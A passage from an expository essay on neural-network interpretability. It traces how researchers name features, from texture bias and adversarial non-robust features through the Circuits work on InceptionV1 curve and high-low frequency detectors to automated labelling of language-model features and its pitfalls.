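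Gale and colleagues then asked volunteers whether pictures computed by activation maximization showed a recognisable object, animal or place. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units in the fifth layer, compared with 59.3 per cent of the output units. For the earlier *Network Dissection*, people could describe 194 of the 256 units in the same layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, but they looked at patches of real photographs, and "red" or "striped" counted as an answer. The number of units people can name depends heavily on what they look at and which names they may use.

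Gale and colleagues accepted that whether to call a unit a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They thought the butterfly unit responded to some unknown property that is more common in pictures of Monarchs than in others. This is the old problem of the untried stimulus, except that here the other 720,000 images could be used to check how poorly the name fit.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

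Texture is one candidate for such a property. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues studied the answers of whole networks rather than single units. They used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to make pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these pictures to people and to networks, and looked at the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

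When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it only 22.1 per cent of the time, and AlexNet 42.9 per cent. A unit labelled an elephant detector in such a network might therefore respond mainly to wrinkled grey skin. Ordinary photographs seldom reveal whether it responds to shape or skin, because elephants nearly always have both.

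Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, so its preference for texture was not an unavoidable result of its design. In 2020, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found that milder changes, such as cropping the training images less severely and adding blur and colour distortion, also made networks rely more on shape. In 2023, Google's very large network ViT-22B chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. The claim that networks see only texture was thus too strong even for the networks of 2019. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) objected that people lacked clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that merely correlates with an object.

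### Useful features that people cannot see

Szegedy and colleagues had also discovered what they called adversarial examples. They could make AlexNet classify photographs of other things as ostriches by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. In tests with handwritten digits, many images altered to fool one network also fooled another trained on a separate set of digits. This was puzzling because there seemed to be no reason for the two networks to share a flaw.

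Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They defined a feature as any function *f* from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb E\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an opponent has made the worst possible small change δ to each input:

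$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. In an invented example, an image has 10,000 pixels, each equal to 0.02*y* plus its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One pixel is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of all the pixels divided by 100 averages 2*y* with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label about 98 per cent of the time. If the opponent shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the label, a tiny change compared with the noise, this result averages −2*y* and its sign is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

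To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat".
2. They changed the pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary trained network classified the photograph as a cat.
3. They labelled the result "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
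4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

Because the new label was random, the visible content of the images did not help predict it. A second version replaced each class with the next one on the list, so every dog received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would then misclassify real dogs. The table gives the accuracy on normal photographs for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

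| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The new networks had learned something from the imperceptible changes that also helps to classify ordinary images of dogs and cats. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a change that reverses those features will cause errors in all of them.

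By this definition, a feature must be useful, as it had to be for the engineers of the 1960s, but people need not be able to see or name it. *Network Dissection* instead evaluates a unit by how well it matches a human label. A unit that computes a non-robust feature matches no label in Broden, so it counts as uninterpretable, however much it contributes to the network's answer.

The title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" overstates what the experiment shows. Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and contained nothing useful for training a new one, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues reported that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. The usefulness of these features therefore seems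 to depend on the training task, much as the usefulness of an engineer's measurement depended on the classifier that received it.

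## The Circuits thread makes the feature its basic unit, 2020 to 2021

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues published the essay *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* defines a feature about as loosely as Ilyas and colleagues had, but also claims that the features in neural networks typically respond to something people can name. It was the first article in the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill written mostly by researchers at the AI company OpenAI. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs.

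Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed to study single units and even single weights, much as early microscopists had studied cells. They took their format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The essay's three claims are:

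1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." Each one corresponds to a direction, and researchers can study and understand it rigorously.
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." Researchers can study and understand circuits just as rigorously.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative, and meant them partly as findings and partly as advice on how to think about networks.

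### What the glossary requires

In the glossary at the end of the essay, a latent variable is a fact about the scene behind the pixels, such as whether the scene contains a car.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | "A scalar function of the input" | The activation of any unit |
| Meaningful feature | One that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input" | A unit for curves or floppy ears |
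| Pure feature | One that responds to a single latent variable | A unit for cars and nothing else |
| Polysemantic feature | One that responds to several unrelated latent variables | A unit for cats and cars |

A feature is defined as a scalar function of the input, which is so broad that almost any network would have features on this definition alone. A scalar is a single number, so the total brightness of a picture qualifies, as does the activation of a unit in an untrained network. The glossary adds that the features in the essay are directions, and often simply individual units. But even a layer of two units has infinitely many directions, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

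The definition of a meaningful feature returns to the idea of a detector. Saying that a unit "genuinely responds" to a curve is a stronger claim than saying that curves excite it, just as "edge detector" is a stronger description than Hubel and Wiesel's "activated by edge". The definition also depends on people, because a property is "articulable" only if somebody can say what it is. The imperceptible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are features by the first definition, and useful ones, but probably not meaningful ones.

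The glossary also includes the empirical claim that features in neural networks are typically meaningful, which connects the two definitions. Unlike the definitions, this claim could turn out to be false, and most of the experiments in the thread bear on it.

Whether a feature is pure can depend on the words available to describe it. The nine-weight filter responds to edges, to one side of a thin line and to single white pixels. These seem like three different things, but "brighter on the right than on the left" describes them all. Olah and colleagues allow for this to some extent by not counting a unit as polysemantic if it responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, since both are dog heads. But they give no rule for deciding when two things are related, so the researcher must decide.

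After thousands of hours studying individual units, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical unit, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. They knew that the papers on texture, adversarial examples and the deletion of units had made others sceptical. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 computer-vision conference, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. Some networks that had learned to play Atari games, however, seemed largely to lack meaningful features. Calling understandable units "typical" was therefore fair for the early layers of InceptionV1 but mostly a guess elsewhere.

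### Ten units for curves

Nearly everyone accepted that networks have edge detectors, but many doubted that they have detectors for ears or faces. Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors as their main test case because they fall between the two. Ten units in an early layer called mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. An arc that bulges upwards has a different orientation from one that bulges downwards, so the orientations cover a full 360°. Units that use curves to detect something else, such as circles or spirals, don't count as curve detectors.

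The essay gives seven arguments that these units really detect curves.

| Argument | Method | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Change an image until the unit responds strongly | The images show curves | Machine learning |
| Dataset examples | Find the ImageNet pictures that excite the unit | The strongest show curves at the expected angle, weaker ones imperfect or tilted curves | Visual neuroscience |
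| Synthetic examples | Draw curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds | The unit responds only near its own angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | Visual neuroscience |
| Joint tuning | Rotate a picture that excites one unit | Its response fades and the unit with the next orientation starts to respond | Visual neuroscience |
| Implementation | Read the weights coming into the unit | They amount to a method for detecting curves | Weights |
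| Use | Read the weights going out of the unit | Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use it as expected | Weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights by hand | The copy behaves much like the original | Weights |

Olah and colleagues cite Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper for the neuroscience methods. The synthetic drawings are the closest match, since Hubel and Wiesel also used simple shapes whose properties they could vary one at a time, and they had no collection of photographs to search.

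Earlier neuroscientists could not use any of the arguments based on weights. The argument from use answers Lehky and Sejnowski's objection that a receptive field can mislead about a unit's function. Olah and colleagues accepted that the seven arguments do not rule out a second kind of stimulus that also activates a unit, which was Mollon's worry about the hand cell. They thought that any such stimulus would have to be rare or weak, and that the evidence met the standards of neuroscience as they understood them.

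### What excites unit 379

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, pointed out that people who disagree about a "curve detector" may have different claims in mind. They separated four:

- Causality: the unit responds to curves, and not to something that tends to accompany them.
- Generality: it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity: it has no meaningful second function.
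- Family: the units together cover all orientations.

To test unit 379, Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. He sorted them into curves at the unit's angle, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45° away from that angle), and images without a curve. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each range of activation, so the rare strong responses were well represented. His labels matched the activations closely, with clear curves at the top of the range and opposing curves at the bottom.

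After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see after-images and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Psychologists had used after-effects of roughly this kind as evidence that people have feature detectors.

The result looks less clear when each image counts as often as it occurs. The unit is active in only 11 per cent of cases, and then usually weakly. Most of the images Cammarata would call curves probably also produce a weak response or none, simply because strong responses are so rare. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each image by its activation, on the grounds that a strong response has more effect on later layers. If 90 images each excite a unit to 10 and another 10 images excite it to 300, the strong responses make up a tenth of the cases but contribute

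$$\frac{10\times300}{10\times300+90\times10}\approx 77\%$$

of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's activation.

Fifty-five per cent is low for a pure curve detector. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and had some evidence for the errors. Before its non-linear step, a unit's response is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives that activation's exact contribution. They made pictures of these contributions, and many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves. The same method showed that the unit responded to clocks, which were common among the images that activated it most strongly, because of their curved rims. I find this evidence fairly convincing for the clocks but weaker for the faint curves,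 because the hand labels were supposed to be an independent check, and here the network's own units were used to correct them.

Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem. Some simple drawings raised the units' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. The units accepted a wide range of radii and responded somewhat to straight edges at the right angle. They also responded to sharp angles when one side lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew as Cammarata and colleagues rounded the corner. But the units are fragile, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift a response by several standard deviations.

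The family's ten units left two large ranges of orientation poorly covered. Other units, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly filled these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders, which look for directions, found curve features in the same layer with preferred orientations inside the gaps. The family claim is therefore better supported for directions than for single units. It was also scientifically useful because it suggested where something was missing.

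One unit in the next layer looks like a detector for upward curves with odd responses at two other angles. But the photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues thought "tilted circle" was a better name. They used it as an example of how interpretation can be subjective.

### Reading the wiring

The curve detectors in mixed3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. Each connection between an early and a late unit is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the late unit is excited when the early unit detects small pieces of curve running in the right direction along that path. When the two units prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

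A simplified version shows what the negative weights achieve. Let *e* be the activation of an early unit at a point *p*, and let a late unit with orientation θ add up five points along its curve:

$$c_\theta=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{p=1}^{5}\big[e_\theta(p)-e_{\theta+180^\circ}(p)\big]\Big)$$

The early units also respond weakly to curves that bulge the opposite way, which Cammarata and colleagues call "echoes". Suppose an early unit gives 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. The late unit then gives 5 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.5 for its own curve. For the opposite curve, it gets 5 × (0.3 − 1) = −3.5, which becomes 0. Without the inhibition, it would still give 1.5 for the opposite curve. These numbers are invented, but the real late units do lack echoes.

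Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that the weights rotate along with the preferred orientation. Rotating the image by one step therefore has the same effect as passing each unit's activation to the next unit in the family. In symbols, with *g* for the rotation and *f* for the list of activations,

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

The symmetry is only approximate, partly because of the gaps. Olah and colleagues chose the four cleanest curve detectors for their diagrams. Still, the symmetry greatly reduces the work, because someone who understands one member of a family mostly understands the others.

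Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a similar arrangement for simple cells, with input from relay cells along a line, but their evidence was only circumstantial. In InceptionV1, researchers can read off every connection and its strength.

Reading the weights has limits too. Beyond the first layer, a researcher can interpret a weight only if they know what the earlier unit detects, so if the early unit is misnamed, the account of the later unit will be wrong. Olah and colleagues also found many small weights whose role they didn't understand. The 5×5 grids between these layers combine two steps of the network's calculation and leave out a non-linear function that separates them.

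The handwritten circuit is the best answer to the worry about names, because it rebuilds the curve detectors from pixels. As Olah describes it, a short Python program set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, following the team's understanding of how edge filters form lines, and how lines and early curves form curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then compared the handwritten units with the originals on drawn curves, and found that they approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. If the team had seriously misunderstood an early layer, the errors would probably have shown up in the final curve detectors.

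Building curve detectors by hand is a demanding test, and physiologists had nothing like it. The test shows that the method Olah's team described is enough to produce them. But the handmade version worked less well with varied colours and textures, so it left out part of what the natural units do.

### Fine texture on one side

Curve detectors are easy to predict in a vision network, but the team had not expected the fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other. Fine patterns have a high spatial frequency, so the team called these units high-low frequency detectors. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), photographs that excite them often show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's tiny head feathers. The units also respond to texture changes within a single object, such as where a music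 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so they do not detect object boundaries as such.

The team tested the name with drawings in which they varied the angle of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. They then looked at the weights and found that all fifteen units draw on the same two groups of units in the previous layer. One group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, both largely regardless of angle. Only the spatial arrangement of the weights differs between the fifteen. If *H* and *L* are the activations of the fine and coarse groups on the left and right, a simplified unit for fine texture on the right computes

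$$h=\max\big(0,\ (H_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{right}})-(H_{\text{left}}-L_{\text{left}})\big)$$

Fine texture everywhere gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a smooth surface everywhere gives −1 + 1 = 0. Fine texture on the right and a smooth surface on the left give 1 + 1 = 2. The nine-weight filter does the same calculation with brightness instead of fineness of texture.

The two groups are also a clear case where the carrier is a direction. The team found each one by factorising the weights, which describes it as a weighted combination of units, so no single unit had to represent "fine texture" alone. InceptionV1's architecture may have made these groups easier to find, because it routes the connections through a small number of intermediate units, but the team found similar groups in networks without that bottleneck.

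In the next layer, the high-low frequency detectors contribute mainly to units that respond to object boundaries. Those units also use brightness edges and colour contrast, and they mostly ignore which side has the finer texture. Olah and colleagues took the case as evidence that their methods also work for features a researcher does not already have in mind. It also supports the names, since the stimulus, the incoming weights and the use in the next layer all fit the same description.

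### Dog heads and cars

ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for them. One circuit, which spans four layers, has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step and then both excite a unit that responds to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call the last step "unioning over cases". With *L* and *R* for the evidence in the two pathways and inhibition at full strength, the final unit would compute

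$$d=\max(0,\,L-R)+\max(0,\,R-L)$$

A head facing either left (*L* = 1, *R* = 0) or right (*L* = 0, *R* = 1) gives 1, and equal evidence for both gives 0. Real inhibition is more graded, so Olah and colleagues say only that the circuit has some properties of an exclusive "or".

The last step resembles the scheme in which several simple cells excite one complex cell, except that the network combines two views of a head instead of several positions of an edge. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. More direct connections also bypass the two pathways, so the diagram doesn't show the whole mechanism. But when the team removed the unit for a head and neck facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right, as the account predicts.

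Some units respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images computed to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it isn't responding to some subtle thing that cats and cars share. Such units make circuits much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible relationships.

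Another circuit suggested how such units might arise. Layer mixed4c has a car unit that detects windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. It connects to several units in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another pure car unit. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer units, and that a later layer can separate dogs from cars again as long as the two don't appear together.

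Two units can illustrate the saving. Suppose unit A responds to terriers, unit B to poodles, and both to cars:

| Photograph | A | B | A + B − 1 | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A later unit that computes A + B − 1 responds only to the car, and one that computes A − B, with negative results set to 0, responds only to the terrier. Two units can therefore represent three properties. The arrangement fails for a photograph of a terrier and a poodle together, which gives (1, 1), the same as a car. This resembles Mollon's problem with the yellow Volkswagen and the silver Citroën, where cells that are unambiguous individually become ambiguous in combination.

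The possible saving grows with the number of units. A layer of *n* units can have at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with *n*.

The car circuit is good evidence that the network could tell cars from dogs, since an earlier layer had already separated them. It is much weaker evidence for why the network then mixed them. In 2020, the idea that superposition saves units was a plausible guess based on very few cases. The idea also raised a problem for the essay's practice of treating single units as features, because if the car feature is spread over several dog units, someone who names those units one at a time will find dogs and may never notice the car.

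### Advice from neuroscientists

In the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thank neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work". In 2019 the vision scientist Brian Wandell had criticised the team for not using tuning curves, which plot a cell's response against one property of the stimulus, such as its angle. He had also pressed them on the importance of families of neurons.

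Both pieces of advice shaped the work on curves. A list of a unit's strongest images shows what it responds to most strongly, while a tuning curve shows how quickly the response falls off. Plotting several tuning curves together shows whether the units respond to different orientations, and such a plot also revealed the gaps. A weaker response from a single curve unit, like one from the nine-weight filter, could come from a fainter curve or a tilted one. Comparing it with the responses of neighbouring units in the family can distinguish the two.

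The team still called each unit a detector and gave each its own name. They didn't need to decide whether the unit or the family carries the information, because the weights into the next layer show which units that layer combines. Cammarata and colleagues modelled their drawn curves on experiments that had looked for curve-detecting cells in animals.

### From other networks to the mouse

Universality had the least support of the three claims. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several networks with different designs, including AlexNet, and in networks trained on photographs of places. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* later reported the second kind in four networks, 29 to 33 per cent of the way through the layers. Each network had a family of these detectors covering all orientations, built from a fine-texture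 and a coarse-texture component.

Earlier researchers had found units in different networks whose activations were highly correlated. Olah and colleagues did not consider that sufficient evidence that the networks had learned the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature in several networks and then show that the same weights produce it in each. The high-low frequency detectors came close to meeting that standard. One feature from an early layer does not show that the same holds for the thousands of units in later layers, and Olah and colleagues left open whether such cases were the rule or the exception.

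If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every new model, but if it mostly failed, they would have to study each important network from scratch.

Olah and colleagues also wondered whether brains learn the same features. Physiologists had already reported cells in V4, an intermediate visual area of the macaque's cortex, that respond to curves. One V4 cell responded strongly to a circle with short lines sticking out of it, much like the comb-like lines that slightly excite the artificial curve units. But people had thought of curves long before they looked inside networks. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" if a network revealed a previously unknown feature and physiologists then found it in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors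 might be a candidate.

A possible match came from the primary visual cortex of mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, first reported it in a preprint. The full account is by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. (Sophia Sanborn, whom the Circuits team had thanked for discussing links with neuroscience, is an author of the article but not of the preprint.) They recorded and tested the same neurons on different days:

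1. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons at a time.
2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. They used the network to compute the best image for a neuron, then 20 more that looked as different from one another as possible but still produced at least 85 per cent of the predicted maximum.
4. They showed these images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons again.

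The different images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, close to the prediction. Other images that were more similar to the best one pixel by pixel produced much weaker responses. So the neurons tolerated particular kinds of change, and the 20 images showed which.

For many neurons, the receptive field had two parts, one that required a fixed pattern and another that responded to almost any piece of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues tested this by building images from one fixed part and random pieces of texture. These images produced 86 per cent of the response to the 20 computed images, while images made entirely of shifted texture produced only 31 per cent. In about 77 per cent of neurons, the texture part preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part.

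Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. In their model, nearly all the neurons preferred images containing a boundary to images with a single pattern of stripes. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in spatial frequency for 39 per cent of neurons, and only in angle for 22 per cent. For most of the others, the sides differed in both.

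The mouse neurons do resemble high-low frequency detectors, which Ding and colleagues did not set out to find. But the resemblance is only between descriptions of how the two respond. The mouse neurons require a particular pattern on one side, whereas the artificial units compare fine and coarse texture more generally. Nobody has shown that the mouse neurons combine a fine-texture input with a coarse-texture input, as the artificial units do. The evidence that the neurons prefer boundaries also comes from a convolutional network's predictions, although tests on living neurons make it less likely that the two-part structure is an artefact of that network. I count this as moderate support for universality, some way short of the decisive case that Olah and colleagues had imagined.

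The evidence also comes from mice. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report that the images that most excite mouse neurons have complex structures, unlike the simple striped patches that describe primate receptive fields. Ding and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare mice with other species, including primates.

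The mouse work also examined the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel could only infer. Ding and colleagues used a dataset of recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse and electron-microscope images of the connections between them. They studied 19 neurons and the 570 others that received signals from them, all in the same upper layers of the cortex. For each neuron, they measured how much the images that strongly excited it varied. The receiving neurons responded strongly to more varied images than the neurons that sent them signals. The average increase was 0.16 on their scale for connected pairs, compared with 0.14 for pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting.

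Ding and colleagues call this the first evidence, at the level of individual neurons, for such a hierarchy within one area and layer of the cortex. The direction of the difference agrees with Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that cells with narrow requirements feed cells with broader ones, but the difference is small and is an average over 706 connected pairs. For the ten curve units in InceptionV1, by contrast, the team could write out each connection and build a working copy.

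## Does the strongest stimulus still name a feature? Evidence from 2021 to 2026

Lettvin's group named a nerve fibre after the quality that excited it most, and most researchers who study language models still name features much the same way. The practice assumes that the inputs that produce the strongest response identify the feature, and that an observer's word for those inputs describes it correctly. Since 2021 several groups have tested both assumptions on text.

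### Labels by the million

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model, GPT-4, write labels for the units of another, GPT-2. Other groups soon did the same for the directions that sparse autoencoders find, which can number in the millions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

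1. Run ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a large language model 40 excerpts in which the feature is active, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked.
3. Ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description to a scoring model, with fresh excerpts, and test how well it can predict the feature's activity.

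Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation, in which the scorer predicts the activation at every token and the score is the correlation with the true values. Paulo and colleagues added cheaper tests, including detection, in which the scorer predicts whether an excerpt activates the feature, and fuzzing, in which it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of the same labels, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation.

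The vocabulary has changed more slowly than the method. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check labels for learned directions, but its prompt describes the task as analysing a neuron. The paper acknowledges that this is inaccurate but keeps the word because it is simpler and works well.

Many labels predict a unit's activation poorly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found an average simulation score of 0.160 across 400 of the GPT-2 units that OpenAI had labelled. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation.

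### Unit 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already found that the sentences that most activate a unit can suggest different features in different collections of text. They tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on about 625,000 sentences from four collections. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a particular song meant. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

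To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a random sample or the sentences that most strongly activated some unit or direction.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest for a unit | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

So the patterns were mostly real, but they did not carry over from one collection to another. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four collections.

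The two edge filters show how this can happen. The direction that adds their activations responds equally to vertical and horizontal edges, and most strongly to diagonal ones. If photographs of tree trunks and seascapes contain no such diagonal edges, someone who tests the direction on tree trunks will call it a vertical-edge feature, and someone who tests it on seascapes will call it a horizontal-edge feature.

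Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for BERT. The four collections occupy different regions of its activation space, so the sentences farthest along any given direction differ between collections. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along a direction tend to resemble one another whatever the direction stands for, as Szegedy and colleagues' images probably did. The annotators also added some noise, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

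Some directions did keep a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This held for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9 per cent in all four collections, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units which predict a specific next word should be less prone to the illusion, especially if researchers test them on many kinds of text, but acknowledges that it could still occur. Testing on a broader collection of text makes a wrong name less likely, but as with Mollon's untried stimulus, nobody can know that the collection is broad enough.

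### Below the strongest examples

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They illustrate each feature with excerpts from the 20 texts that activate it most. For one feature, the excerpts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

They also checked weaker activations by having another model rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations fitted the labels very well and the weak ones less well. For example, the bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges and to other sights in San Francisco. A feature for transport infrastructure responds strongly to trains and tunnels, and weakly to assembly instructions that specify which hole a part goes through.

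Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. A weak activation might indicate low confidence, as Barlow thought a low firing rate did in a neuron. The feature might respond more weakly to less typical cases, the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong. They are not very worried, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, as Cammarata and colleagues had argued for the curve detectors. But the total effect of the weak activations also depends on how common they are.

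Paulo and colleagues measured how the choice of examples affects a feature's label. They scored more than 500 features, each on 100 texts that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 texts that did not. Labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range covered more of these but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest texts cannot reveal this trade-off. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had tried to guard against the problem by recomputing its scores on randomly selected fragments alone. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites work showing that people can easily manipulate explanations based only on the highest activations,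 which also creates a risk of deliberate deception.

A label can also fail in the other direction, if the feature is inactive when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated each of OpenAI's labels as a claim that the unit is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates.

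Researchers can improve a feature's name considerably by choosing new stimuli to separate rival descriptions, which a list of the strongest examples cannot do. One Claude feature was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a typo detector either. It did respond to division by zero and to invalid inputs, and they settled on the name "code error". Lettvin's group did something similar when they fixed the fly-sized object to the photograph and moved the two together. Nobody has run such tests by hand for all 34 million features in the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained.

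### Good scores from a random network

In 2011 Le and colleagues had compared their face unit with the best unit in the same network before training, and found that training made a clear difference. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on language models. They used the Pythia family of transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models), with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each size they trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the model:

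- the normal trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the tables that translate between words and activations;
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers for a word each time the word occurred.

They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

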